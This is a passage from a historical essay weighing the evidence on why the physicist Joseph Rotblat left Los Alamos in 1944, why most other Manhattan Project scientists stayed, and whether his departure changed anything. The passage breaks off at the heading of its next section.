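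Documents support several parts of the story. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen at Los Alamos, since he did not become British until January 1946. He left in December 1944, and the suspicion that he was a spy outlasted de Silva's supposed admission that the file on him was worthless. According to FBI records, the file accused him of leaving his friend in Santa Fe a blank cheque to pay for a communist cell. In 1950 the FBI traced her to California, where she flatly denied it. Nobody had cashed the cheque, which was meant for goods unavailable in wartime Britain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that the United States did not let him back in until 1964 because of the spying accusation.

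In *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), Underwood argues that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with some of what he said about Los Alamos. Rotblat said that all his documents had disappeared with the lost box, but the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds personal papers from his time at Los Alamos. Either he did not pack everything in the box or he later got some of its contents back. A box may still have gone missing, but Rotblat told the story with more certainty than the evidence in the archive supports.

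He also seems to have misremembered when he arrived. He told Sherwin it was January 1944, but Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, found that Groves's appointment book has Rotblat visiting his Washington office on 25 February, on his way to Los Alamos. The mistake is small and normal after 45 years, but Rotblat was equally firm about the date of Chadwick's news, which may also be wrong.

The only evidence for Rotblat's stated reason for leaving is his own account. A 1944 letter giving his wife, Tola, as the reason would not prove him wrong, because he and Chadwick had agreed to tell that story. If security officers forbade him to state his real reason, he is unlikely to have written it down at the time.

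### Groves's remark about the Soviets

Rotblat did not always report the remark in the same way. In Rotblat's 1985 account, Groves spoke of the real purpose of the bomb, though Rotblat cautioned that he might not have the exact words. In the 1989 interview, subduing the Russians was one purpose of the project. In the e-mails, according to The New York Review of Books, it was to keep the Russians in check. If the Soviet Union was the real target, the race with Germany was a pretext, which makes Rotblat's shock easier to understand. But it is easier to believe that the Soviet Union was one consideration among several, in which case Groves was only expressing a view that many American officers would have shared.

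The historian Barton Bernstein questioned whether Rotblat had remembered the dinner accurately. Nobody else who was there is on record confirming it. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick said nothing, that he himself was too stunned to reply, and that he might have mentioned it afterwards to one colleague, the physicist Martin Deutsch. It also seems odd that Groves, who tried hard to stop his own scientists from learning about each other's work, would share his view of an ally with a Pole he had met a month earlier.

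On the other hand, Groves later said much the same thing under oath. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that within about two weeks of taking over the project he had come to regard Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the project on that basis. This was at the height of the Cold War, when it did him no harm to seem to have suspected Russia early. Still, the opinion Rotblat attributed to him was not wholly foreign to him. The appointment book also places Groves at Los Alamos twice that March, from the 1st to the 3rd and from the 25th to the 29th. Norris thinks the second visit is the more likely occasion, since Rotblat had only just arrived in the country during the first.

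Brown suggested another explanation for Groves's indiscreet remark, that he was testing Rotblat's loyalty. Groves had bent the rules to admit a foreigner who planned to return to a country the Red Army was about to enter, and he may well have wanted to see whether an insult to the Soviets would provoke Rotblat into revealing his views. If it was a test, Groves learned very little from it, because Rotblat stayed silent. Bernstein replied in a letter to Brown that the idea was interesting and responsible and could not be dismissed, but that he was not prepared to embrace it. That seems right, because the idea fits the circumstances but no direct evidence supports it.

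Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, does not find the remark implausible either, though he thinks it has "an element of being 'too perfect'". In a comment on that article, Norris pointed out that Rotblat kept working at Los Alamos for another eight months. This is a serious problem for popular versions in which the dinner drove him out. According to Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a review of Brown's biography, the remark disillusioned Rotblat and the news about Germany completed the process.

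Norris's point is a weaker objection to Rotblat's own version. Rotblat had joined because Hitler might get a bomb, and Groves's opinion of the Russians did not make that any less likely. As long as he believed a German bomb was possible, he had a reason to stay, however he felt about the general. He told the writer in The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but had not ultimately caused him to leave. The dinner may have made him more willing to go, but his reason for leaving would be the same if Groves had never made the remark.

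### When did he learn about Germany?

The date of Chadwick's news matters more. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had the news in October, but Allied troops did not take Strasbourg, where the Alsos team found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, until late November 1944. Norris writes that Groves finally accepted this at the end of November or the beginning of December. Groves then tried to limit who knew, to keep the scientists working.

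Sherwin was surprised and asked whether he was sure. Rotblat insisted that he was, because the conversation with Chadwick had made up his mind. He thought intelligence officers had known something before Alsos supplied direct proof. Sherwin objected that Philip Morrison, another Los Alamos physicist, had told him he was still studying supply movements for signs of German work until quite late.

One explanation is that Rotblat was right about October and Chadwick was passing on an early assessment that evidence from Strasbourg later confirmed. Chadwick had access to secret intelligence that ordinary scientists at Los Alamos did not. Rotblat recalled that, on an earlier visit, Chadwick had told him the Germans were building strange structures on the French and Belgian coasts, perhaps to fire radioactive material at London. Chadwick asked him to work out whether this was possible, and Rotblat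 concluded that the Germans could not make enough of the material to do real harm. So Chadwick could easily have heard in October that the Germans were thought to be far behind.

Alternatively, Chadwick may have been reporting what Alsos had found, and Rotblat later remembered the conversation as a month or more earlier than it was. The writer in The New York Review of Books assumed this, and supposed that Groves had told Chadwick, who told Rotblat. But between the first days of December and Christmas Eve, Rotblat would then have had to hear the news, make his request, learn about the file, refute it, attend a farewell party, travel to Washington, stay there for a few days and reach his ship in New York. That is possible in wartime but tight. A conversation in October would have left about two months for the same events.

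October is therefore somewhat more likely, even though Rotblat's dates were not always reliable. But in October, people who had not yet seen the evidence could have given him only their judgement that the Germans were probably not building a bomb, and Groves was not yet persuaded. Rotblat had stayed since the spring because he could not exclude a German shortcut, so he must either have trusted Chadwick's source a great deal or have already wanted to leave. Very likely both were true. He told Sherwin that he had been growing unhappier for months.

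In either case, Germany was still fighting when Rotblat sailed, although Wellerstein's article at one point repeats a version of the legend in which he left after the war in Europe had ended. He left because the danger of a German atomic bomb had gone, at a time when nobody knew how long the war would last.

### Did the British push him out?

Wellerstein reports that Brown believes Rotblat "was actually pushed out". The argument begins with Rotblat's nationality. Groves had made an exception to admit him, and had wanted to see him in person first. According to Wellerstein, Groves worried that people would take what they had learned on the project to other countries after the war. Rotblat clearly posed that risk, because he had refused British citizenship in order to be able to go home.

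The quarrel over the French scientists then made foreigners on the British side much more of a liability. At British insistence, Groves had let several French physicists join the project, but he kept them in Canada and away from American data. After the liberation of Paris, they wanted to go home and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was by then openly a communist. Groves disliked this very much, and it became a diplomatic row between the United States and Britain. Brown argues that Chadwick, who had to keep the Americans content, had an interest in simplifying matters by removing all non-British members, including Rotblat, from the British Mission.

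Brown writes that Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return, and told him so in a letter afterwards. Rotblat knew more about cyclotrons than anyone then in England and had a mass of information about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. Finney adds that he went back with instructions to restart the Liverpool cyclotron. Chadwick's letter is better evidence than anyone's memory because he wrote it at about the time. It shows that he was content to have Rotblat in Liverpool, but not that he had sent him there. Even if Chadwick had first opposed the departure, he might well have said good things about it later out of kindness.

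The timing does not help Brown's case. Wellerstein first dated the French dispute to the end of the war in Europe, then corrected this to December 1944 in a footnote. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the dispute came too late to be the reason, although it may have made Chadwick and Groves happier to see him go. If he asked only in December, the two coincide and Brown's case is much stronger. The date Sherwin queried therefore matters to Rotblat's motive as well as to the history of Alsos.

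Rotblat's account also casts doubt on the idea that he was pushed out. He remembered Chadwick as reluctant to let him go, worried about American reactions and unconvinced by his reasons. Rotblat often remarked that Chadwick was exceptionally reserved, so Chadwick may not have shared what was on his mind. But someone who wanted a colleague to go is unlikely to have begun by telling him to stay. Nor did sending Rotblat to Liverpool prevent him from taking what he knew to Poland, which was the danger that worried Groves, and it put him closer to Poland. For the Americans, the benefit was that he would learn nothing more and would be Britain's responsibility.

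Brown may be right about why the authorities released Rotblat so readily, and Rotblat may be right about why he asked to leave. The two explanations conflict only if Rotblat never asked, or asked because Chadwick had told him to. Wellerstein's report of Brown's argument includes no evidence of either. Brown has recently been more cautious, describing the circumstances in 2025 as "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble".

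### Do mixed motives weaken the case?

The personal element Rotblat is most likely to have left out is his wife, Tola. She wrote her last letter to him in December 1939, and he had tried for months to bring her out through Denmark, Belgium and Italy before the war closed each route. In December 1944 he did not know whether she was alive. He learned in 1945 that six members of his family had survived but that Tola, whom the Germans had murdered at Belzec, had not.

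So the cover story was partly true. A man in Rotblat's position would have wanted to be in Europe, especially in 1944, when the Red Army had reached eastern Poland and he might soon be able to search for his wife. The news about the German project came in the same months, so nobody can tell from the timing of his departure which of the two led him to leave.

Rotblat had been separated from Tola since 1939, yet he still crossed the Atlantic to work on the bomb while he thought that Germany might build one. This favours his own explanation for leaving. Once he no longer feared a German bomb, he had no reason to stay in New Mexico that outweighed his wish to go home. On this view, both motives contributed to his departure, and he would have been lying only if he had said that his family did not matter. His warning that he had left out personal elements is consistent with this.

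Brown also points out that Rotblat continued nuclear work after he came home, which complicates the story of his departure. He taught nuclear physics for several years, including to people he knew would join the British atomic programme, before he moved into medicine and campaigning. In 1944 he objected to building a bomb after the German threat had gone, not to all nuclear work, so his later teaching is consistent with his reason for leaving. He seems to have reached his wider objections only after Hiroshima.

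Rotblat's mixed motives make him a less clear example for other people. He was unusually free to leave because he was not American, had a job waiting in Liverpool, answered to Chadwick rather than to Oppenheimer, and had always planned to go back to Europe. An American physicist with a family at Los Alamos and a career in the United States would have given up more by leaving. Rotblat's example therefore cannot show how strong a person's conscience must be to leave when everything else favors staying, though his private reasons for going do not show that his own conscience was weak.

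### Was he the only one?

Writers very often say that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. British Pugwash's *The Life and Work of Prof Joseph Rotblat*, Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) and the museum's introduction to Sherwin's interview all state this as fact. The same museum's biography says more cautiously that he left "ostensibly on grounds of conscience". The abstract of Underwood's paper calls him the only scientist to walk out, without mentioning moral reasons. Taken literally, that claim is not credible for a project of this size, and Gregory Breit had already left the early American bomb research in 1942 because he was unhappy about security.

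To prove that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience, a historian would need to know why every other scientist left. Rotblat's case shows how hard that would be. Security officers told him to conceal his reason, his colleagues heard that he was anxious about his wife, and the public learned otherwise only because he lived long enough for an editor to persuade him to write about it. If another physicist had withdrawn in the same way in 1944 and died in 1970, the files would give illness, a family difficulty or a university post as the reason. Only a few thousand people knew what they were working on and so could have left for reasons of conscience, but that is enough for one or two to have gone unnoticed.

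Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos during the war and later said that conscience was the reason. A writer in The New York Review of Books qualified the claim, saying he was the only one "as far as I know". Meitner, Born and Rasetti are not counterexamples, because they refused to join in the first place.

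## Why did so few others leave?

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have stayed because they thought the bomb would end the war with Japan, or because they never reconsidered why they were building it. A smaller number discussed their doubts but also stayed. The soldiers on the staff could not resign, and secrecy made it hard for doubters to find each other.

Rotblat asked this question in his 1985 essay. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his departure, so he based his answer on conversations from before he asked to leave and from long after the war. Most often, he heard that people had stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others were willing to wait until Japan surrendered before joining it, because they thought a quick end to the war would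 save American lives. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped once the German danger had passed, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat names nobody and gives no numbers, and he had himself left the project. Other scientists explained their own reasons, but mostly thirty to fifty years later, when they knew what had happened at Hiroshima. Only a few documents from the time are relevant, and they concern the project's leaders rather than its staff.

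### Curiosity and momentum

Many scientists remembered the work as thrilling. *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb* (Moseley, 1995) collected the memories of Princeton professors who had worked at Los Alamos. One of them, Rubby Sherr, designed the device that released neutrons into the plutonium at the moment of implosion. When he saw the Trinity explosion, he thought, "My God, this is the world's greatest experiment!" His next thought was that mankind might have been better off if nature had made the bomb impossible. Val Fitch, an Army technician who later won a Nobel Prize, enjoyed the "unbounded intellectual activity".

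The San Diego Reader's *Manhattan Project alums in San Diego reflect on Hiroshima* is based on interviews that the reporter David Smollar conducted in 1985. In one, Hugh Bradner, who worked on implosion, recalled the excitement of spending every day with colleagues who were "very, very bright and very, very quick". But he said they were also excited to be fighting for their country. Neither he nor Sherr nor Fitch gave curiosity as the reason they carried on after Germany's defeat.

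Curiosity could justify staying only until the test. The scientists who meant to speak up after it had three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and some had no break between the two. George Reynolds, a naval officer who worked on the firing circuits, had arranged to leave as soon as the test succeeded for the Pacific island of Tinian, where crews were to assemble the bombs and load them onto aircraft.

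Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb as a young theorist, gave an explanation that is missing from Rotblat's list. In the BBC's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), he said that the German danger had "started me off on a process of action". Everyone worked very hard together, and he said that once you have decided to do a project like that, you keep trying to succeed. When Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this failure to reconsider immoral.

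Feynman had needed a reason to start, but not to continue, because continuing took no decision. He was confessing to this, not to curiosity or a lack of scruples. The same may well have been true of many others, although it is hard to confirm, because people rarely remember failing to ask themselves a question. Feynman also judged himself harshly for how he reacted to the news from Hiroshima. He remembered sitting drunk on a Jeep and playing the drums while people there were dying.

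A comparison with Chicago partly supports his explanation. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had largely solved their main problems by 1944, and the pace of work there was slower. They began to discuss what atomic energy would mean after the war. At Los Alamos, where staff were racing to assemble the bombs, few people questioned whether to go on, although everyone there knew that Japan lacked the resources to build one. Having time to think probably did encourage debate, but the Chicago scientists who had doubts mostly wrote reports and petitions instead of resigning. Overwork may therefore explain the lack of debate at Los Alamos, but it does not explain why the few who did question the work stayed.

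### The war with Japan

After Germany surrendered, the United States was still fighting Japan, and for many Americans at Los Alamos that was reason enough to continue. Fitch had lost friends in the war and knew men who were fighting in the Pacific. When he saw the Trinity explosion in July 1945, his only thought was that the war would soon be over. According to Byers, historians still debate whether the bombs were necessary to make Japan surrender before the Allied invasion planned for 1 November 1945.

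Concern for American lives was sometimes mixed with anger. Harold Agnew, a 24-year-old physicist, flew to Hiroshima in an instrument plane behind the bomber and filmed the destruction. Several of his school friends had died in the war. He told Smollar that he phoned old colleagues every 6 August and they told each other the Japanese "sure as hell deserved it". John Clark, an explosives expert, expected the Japanese to fight to the last man. "We had the bomb. Why not use it?" he said, though he later came to think that the United States could have held off bombing Nagasaki.

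Agnew thought the scientists who wanted to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city were mostly refugees from Europe. They knew people the Nazis had murdered but nobody in the Pacific war, he believed, and so got "cold feet" once Germany surrendered. Refugees such as Szilard and Franck did lead the protests in Chicago. But Robert Wilson, who was born in Wyoming, and Philip Morrison, who grew up in Pittsburgh, also wanted a demonstration, which Agnew's theory does not explain.

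Morrison's case shows that a scientist could have serious doubts about using the bomb and never consider leaving. He came to Los Alamos from Chicago in August 1944, when the laboratory was expanding to solve its problems with implosion. In the *Phillip Morrison Interview* (1999), he said the place struck him as a military camp. Though a civilian, he felt he had "enlisted for the duration", and he thought most people who arrived that summer felt like soldiers. In April 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he and another physicist, Marshall Holloway, took on the added responsibility of making sure that the plutonium core and everything around it would be ready.

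Morrison said that by the time of the test the context had changed, and the Pacific war was the only place left to use the bomb. He knew the government would probably use it there. According to La Nación's *El relato de un científico que ayudó a fabricar la bomba atómica*, he had led a group of young physicists who wanted to demonstrate the bomb in public first, and he hoped to invite an international delegation to the desert. He told the BBC in 1975 that this had been an illusion in wartime. After the test, he went to Tinian and helped assemble the Nagasaki bomb. *Rrëfimi i një fizikani amerikan për bombardimin atomik të Nagasakit*, an Albanian translation of Macdonald's BBC article about the interview, gives the article's original English headline as "I didn't think of stopping at any time".

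Morrison told the BBC that he and his colleagues had acted out of concern for humanity, and that perhaps this was their sin. He did not claim that the bombing was harmless or that it was none of his business. He seems to have seen his duty as like that of a soldier, who does not usually go home because he disagrees with a plan. Rotblat, by contrast, considered himself free to leave once the German danger had passed.

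### Careers and deference

Fear for one's career is the hardest of Rotblat's reasons to test, because few people admit to it. The later careers of two doubters suggest that the fear was exaggerated. Wilson went on to direct Fermilab, a leading American particle physics laboratory, although Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered's *Robert Wilson (1914-2000)* notes that he refused all work that required a security clearance after the war. William Nierenberg, a 26-year-old graduate student at Oak Ridge, circulated a statement among colleagues in the spring of 1945 asking the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. He later directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. But neither man had left during the war, and a young physicist in 1945 could not have known whether leaving would be safe.

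Many of them were very young. Wilson was about 27 when he joined, roughly the average age at Los Alamos, and had held a doctorate for three years. Nierenberg told Smollar that his statement might have had some effect if he had been ten years older.

There is better evidence that some scientists left the decision to others. Herbert York, who worked on uranium separation under Ernest Lawrence, remembered that his reflections on hearing about Hiroshima "were not much". He and the other young scientists wanted to help win the war. Lawrence did not encourage them to think about politics and believed they should concentrate on their work. The attitude Rotblat took for a lack of moral scruples may partly have been what senior scientists expected of their juniors.

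### Robert Wilson's meeting

Wilson had more reason than most to leave. He had been a pacifist before the war, and he brought his research group from Princeton to Los Alamos to run the cyclotron. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he told Owen Gingerich that he had asked Oppenheimer early on why the Russians were not involved. Wilson feared terrible problems after the war if the project succeeded without them. Oppenheimer always changed the subject. Wilson thought Oppenheimer might have feared eavesdroppers or not fully trusted him.

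Sometime between January and April 1945, Wilson put up notices for a meeting in the cyclotron building on the "Impact of the Gadget". "Gadget" was the laboratory's code word for the bomb, and Wilson meant the title to mock the solemn lectures he had heard at Princeton on the impact of one thing on another. Oppenheimer called him in and warned that he would get into trouble with Army intelligence. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

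About twenty people met in the cold building, among them the physicist Victor Weisskopf. They asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was won, or as good as won. Oppenheimer took part and, in Wilson's words, "dominated the meeting". The argument that prevailed went roughly as follows:

1. Delegates from many countries were due to meet in San Francisco on 25 April to set up the United Nations.
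2. If nobody had shown by then that the bomb worked, the military might keep it secret after the war.
3. The delegates would then be planning the peace without knowing about the most important new weapon.
4. If the United States could build the bomb, so could other countries, and a peace that ignored it would not be a true one.
5. The laboratory should therefore finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

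This was a serious moral argument that made the wish for a lasting peace a reason to stay. It owed a lot to Niels Bohr, whom Wilson called almost the conscience of the project. When Gingerich asked whether people had carried on because the work was too much fun to stop, Wilson answered by talking about Bohr. But he also began to describe the meeting's conclusion as "the rationalization", so by 1982 he may have trusted the argument less than he had at the meeting.

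The argument also depended on dates and decisions that the scientists did not control. The delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, before the laboratory tested the bomb on 16 July. Wilson and his colleagues had wanted to reveal the bomb to the world, but they could not stop the government from revealing it by destroying a city. Rotblat had made a similar mistake in 1939, when he assumed that a British bomb would serve only as a threat.

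Oppenheimer's influence probably mattered as much as his reasoning. Wilson had taken his courses at Berkeley and, as a division head, now saw him often. Wilson said he always felt "about a foot taller" in Oppenheimer's presence. Anyone at the meeting would have found it difficult to resign after hearing Oppenheimer explain why the work served peace.

Wilson later wished that he had left. Word and Silence's *week of the bomb wednesday* (2019), a blogger's collection of quotations, includes his remark that he would like to think he would have stopped when Germany was defeated, thought it over and "walked away from Los Alamos at that time". In another quotation there, he says he had thought he was fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". A blog is a weak source for his exact words, but the regret is consistent with what he told Gingerich, that he returned to his pacifism after the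 war and would have nothing to do with secret projects.

### What the leaders wanted the bomb for

Wilson and Rotblat both thought of the bomb as a response to Hitler, but by the time Germany surrendered, the project's leaders had been planning for two years to use it on Japan. On 5 May 1943, when Los Alamos was barely two months old, the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw Groves's work, discussed where to use the first bomb. According to the minutes, which Byers quotes, the general view was that the best target would be "a Japanese fleet concentration", in water deep enough to make an unexploded bomb hard to recover. The committee preferred a Japanese target because it thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed.

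The leaders chose a Japanese target partly because they feared what German physicists might do with an unexploded bomb, so the choice does not show that they cared less about Germany. Cirincione writes in *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?* that when the American work began, the bomb was "seen as purely defensive" and scientists thought a civilised nation could never use it. Some scientists did think so, but the minutes show that by May 1943 the people supervising the project were discussing which ships to drop it on, so officials did not see it only as a deterrent.

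In September 1944, three months before Rotblat left, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note agreeing that, once a bomb was available, they might use it against the Japanese "after mature consideration". Byers adds that several historians who searched the documents concluded that the Allies never systematically considered using the bomb in Europe.

On 27 March 1945, Groves recorded that the under-secretary of war had asked him whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves answered that he had heard no rumours of it, but that if anyone did flinch, it would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead".

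Groves does not say in the record what made it necessary. He mentioned only reputations, although Japan was still fighting and he had long regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy. The project had cost an enormous amount, and its leaders would have had to explain an unused bomb to Congress. At the least, they had already decided not to stop and reconsider when the war with Germany ended. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Cirincione quotes, argues that there was never a single decision to use the bomb. Scientists like Feynman therefore heard no announcement that would have made them ask whether their own reason for working still held.

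### When the staff learned about Germany

Most of Rotblat's colleagues learned much later than he did that Germany had no bomb project. Wilson, a division head, said of the German failure, "We understood that at the end of the war." His memory is consistent with Norris's account that Groves held the news back to keep the scientists working, but the usual secrecy about intelligence would also have kept it from them.

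The people at Wilson's meeting knew that Germany was losing the war but, unlike Rotblat, they probably did not know that it had no bomb. A physicist who still feared a last-minute German weapon had a good reason to stay that winter.

This cannot explain why the scientists stayed after 7 May 1945. Everyone knew that Germany had surrendered, whatever Groves had told them about its physicists. The test was ten weeks later and the bombing of Hiroshima thirteen weeks later, and nobody is known to have left the laboratory on grounds of conscience in that time.

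### Soldiers, the draft and the mesa

Many people at Los Alamos were not free to leave because they were soldiers, and walking away would have been desertion. Fitch was an enlisted man in the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit that assisted the scientists. The Nuclear Museum's *Jay Wechsler's Interview* describes how the Army suddenly transferred another soldier from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. A soldier could have asked for another posting, but Fitch considered himself very lucky not to be fighting in Europe or the Pacific like many people he knew.

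Civilians could refuse, and George Reynolds did before he became a naval officer. As a graduate student at Princeton, he came under heavy pressure to join the project. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, wrote to the university asking for him by name, and James Conant, another senior official, summoned him to Washington. Reynolds wanted to clear obstacles from landing beaches, so in 1944 he joined the Navy instead. The Navy cancelled his training and gave him four days to report to New Mexico.

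Reynolds had no moral objection to the bomb, but his experience shows what a young man who did would have faced. He could say no to Bush and Conant as long as he was a civilian, but if he gave up his war research, he would probably lose the draft protection that came with it. Once he was in uniform, the military could send him back to the laboratory he had left. Reynolds's draft board reprimanded him for not staying a civilian, which suggests it thought physicists were more useful in laboratories. An older man, a woman or a foreigner such as Rotblat had less to fear from the draft.

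The isolation of the site cut people off from outside advice, but it also made the laboratory hard to give up. Morrison said he knew somebody in fifteen or twenty of the thirty houses he passed on his way to work. Meat, petrol and tyres were scarce everywhere, yet he thought the Army looked after people at Los Alamos better than anyone had looked after him in Chicago. Walter Kauzmann, a chemist, had been ill all winter in the smog near Pittsburgh, and he first asked about the project because two visiting recruiters had suntans. Anyone who resigned would lose their home and most of their friends along with the job.

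A civilian could still leave despite these obstacles. Rotblat got his release within about two months, despite accusations of spying in his file. The obstacles would have discouraged the undecided, and they mattered more to soldiers and young men than to the senior physicists whose resignations would have attracted attention.

### How a silent withdrawal hides other people's doubts

Secrecy also made it hard for scientists to judge what their colleagues thought. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which many members of a group privately doubt something while each believes that the others accept it. A silent withdrawal can keep a group in that state:

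1. A physicist has doubts about the bomb. She cannot see what her colleagues think, only that they come to work every day.
2. She takes this as a sign that they approve. She also comes to work every day, so they draw the same conclusion about her.
3. One colleague leaves because of his doubts. Giving up a job is costly, so his departure would be convincing evidence that a respected scientist thought the work was wrong.
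4. He tells everyone that he is worried about his family. His colleagues feel sorry for him and learn nothing about his doubts.
5. The physicist still knows of nobody who has left over the bomb. She would have to be the first, and she may wonder whether her doubts are reasonable at all.

A scientist who hides his real reason for leaving can keep several others from leaving too. Suppose that five scientists have doubts. One will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave if one colleague has already left in protest, the third if two have, and so on. If the first gives his real reason, all five may leave. If he gives a false one, the second sees no protest to follow and stays, and so do the other three, even though their opinions are the same in both cases.

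Rotblat's cover story could have kept others at Los Alamos from following his example, though no document shows that it did. He worked in Wilson's cyclotron group until he left in December 1944. Between a few weeks and four months later, about twenty people met in the cyclotron building to ask why they were still making a bomb. If they believed his cover story, they did not know that Rotblat had asked the same question and left because of his answer.

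The Army also kept scientists apart in other ways. At Chicago it ordered the younger ones to meet only in twos and threes. They got around this by booking a small room with a large anteroom and holding their discussion in the anteroom while supposedly waiting to go in. John Simpson, one of the organisers, later recalled that he had not known that Franck, Szilard and other senior colleagues were already discussing the same questions. When Nierenberg took his statement around Oak Ridge, he did not know about the similar petition in Chicago. Wilson was better informed. He travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and could tell each laboratory what people at the other were saying.

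Wilson's meeting is also the best evidence against overstating the role of silence. The people there heard each other's doubts that evening and still agreed to finish the bomb. Hearing about Rotblat might have shown them that leaving was possible, but to leave they would also have had to reject Oppenheimer's argument.

### Did most of them simply think the work was right?

The plainest explanation is that few people thought they should leave. York told Smollar that people greatly exaggerated the scientists' remorse, and that "almost no one" said they would refuse to do the work again. Bradner said that hardly anyone voiced anguish at the time and that it only gradually became "popular to wear sackcloth". Kauzmann had "no doubt that we did the right thing", and thought there might otherwise have been a third world war.

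Smollar's interviewees were an unusual group. Agnew went on to run Los Alamos, York was the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, and Clark supervised more than forty hydrogen bomb tests. People who spend their lives on nuclear weapons are unlikely to conclude that they should have quit in 1945. But Kauzmann returned to university chemistry and was just as sure that he had been right to stay. Rotblat's sample was probably skewed the other way, since he met many of his old colleagues again at the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists worried about nuclear weapons.

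Bradner observed that nobody spoke of anguish, which could mean either that there was very little of it or that people felt it and kept quiet. Nobody surveyed opinion at Los Alamos during the war, so it is impossible to say how many felt it. Still, the recollections of people who felt no conflict are too many and too varied to dismiss as excuses, and Feynman confessed to failing to ask a question, not to suppressing a doubt. Most of the staff probably approved of the work or did not think about it, and the silence around Rotblat's departure could only have affected the minority who were already uneasy.

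Even within that minority, most had aims that leaving would not serve. Wilson, Morrison and Nierenberg all hoped that the government would demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, which required somebody to finish building it. Nierenberg thought that using it without warning was "a moral problem", yet he told Smollar that he did not regret his work. Someone who believed, as Rotblat did, that the project had lost its purpose could act on that belief by leaving, but those who objected only to how the government meant to use the bomb had more reason to stay and argue.

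## What did leaving change, compared with staying to argue?

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the atomic bomb, and the scientists who stayed and argued did not prevent its use on Japan. He and the others had more influence after August 1945, when they could make their case in public. Leaving Los Alamos also contributed less to Rotblat's later disarmament work than popular accounts suggest, since he did most of that work before the public knew why he had left.

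### Did his departure slow the bomb?

The best check on whether Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb is Groves's forecasts, which hardly moved in a year. In August 1944, before Rotblat asked to leave, Groves told Marshall to expect a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. On 23 April 1945 Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum for Secretary of War Henry Stimson, still expected it "about 1 August". The National Security Archive's *Plan of Operations* (1945), dated 24 July, predicts it would be ready between 1 and 10 August, and the *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* leaves the predictions for the first three bombs unchanged. An American crew dropped the uranium bomb on 6 August.

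The plutonium bomb fell behind schedule. Groves had hoped for an implosion weapon in the late spring of 1945, and in April he blamed "scientific difficulties" for the delay. But Rotblat had not worked on implosion, and he said in his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that shaping the explosives, the hardest part, was not his field. Gosling writes that the whole project went "from doubtful to probable" between July 1944 and April 1945, and Rotblat left in the middle of that period.

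There is no sign that his leaving delayed the bomb. Forecasts like these could not show a small loss, such as a measurement that took a colleague two weeks longer. But there is little reason to expect a delay, because the date of the uranium bomb depended mainly on how fast Oak Ridge could separate uranium-235, and an experimental physicist in New Mexico had little effect on that.

Rotblat's departure did not make the project's leaders reconsider. Three months after he left, Groves said that he had heard of nobody flinching from using the bomb. Groves either had not heard Rotblat's reason for leaving or did not think it worth mentioning.

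### Back to nuclear physics

Rotblat continued to work in nuclear physics and for the government after he left. Brown writes that Chadwick intended him to revive the depleted Liverpool department and cyclotron research in England, and to collate the data that British scientists were bringing home from the American project. *Joseph Rotblat's return to Liverpool University* (Underwood, 2011) reports that Rotblat had written a memorandum on nuclear research by February 1945. None of this was weapon design, but the same data could be used for basic research, power stations or a bomb, and in 1947 the British government secretly decided to build a bomb.

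The Chadwicks do not seem to have regarded Rotblat as an opponent of the project. On 14 August 1945, eight days after Hiroshima, Aileen Chadwick wrote of "much jubilation at success" and supposed that Liverpool was basking in the glory. She can hardly have known how Rotblat felt. He had learned that year that his wife was dead, and Brown writes that the news from Japan deepened his despair. He resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave academic nuclear physics for medicine.

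The move to medicine took five years. Meanwhile, as Finney describes, he took leading roles under the new government's Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, working on particle accelerators and on photographic emulsions that record the tracks of particles. He also planned a much larger accelerator for Liverpool, which needed 1,500 tons of steel during severe shortages. He proposed to put it beside the crypt of an unfinished Catholic cathedral, where the terrain would help contain the radiation.

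In 1949 Rotblat applied for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Chadwick tried hard to keep him. Rotblat told Brown that Chadwick finally warned him he was close to election to the Royal Society and would never get in if he took the job. He took it, and the society did not elect him until he was 86, after Rudolf Peierls, who had stayed at Los Alamos, took up his case. Giving up nuclear physics seems to have hurt his career more than giving up bomb work. In his 1985 essay, Rotblat explained that the bomb had convinced him that even pure research is soon put to some use, so he wanted to choose the use himself.

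### The campaigner

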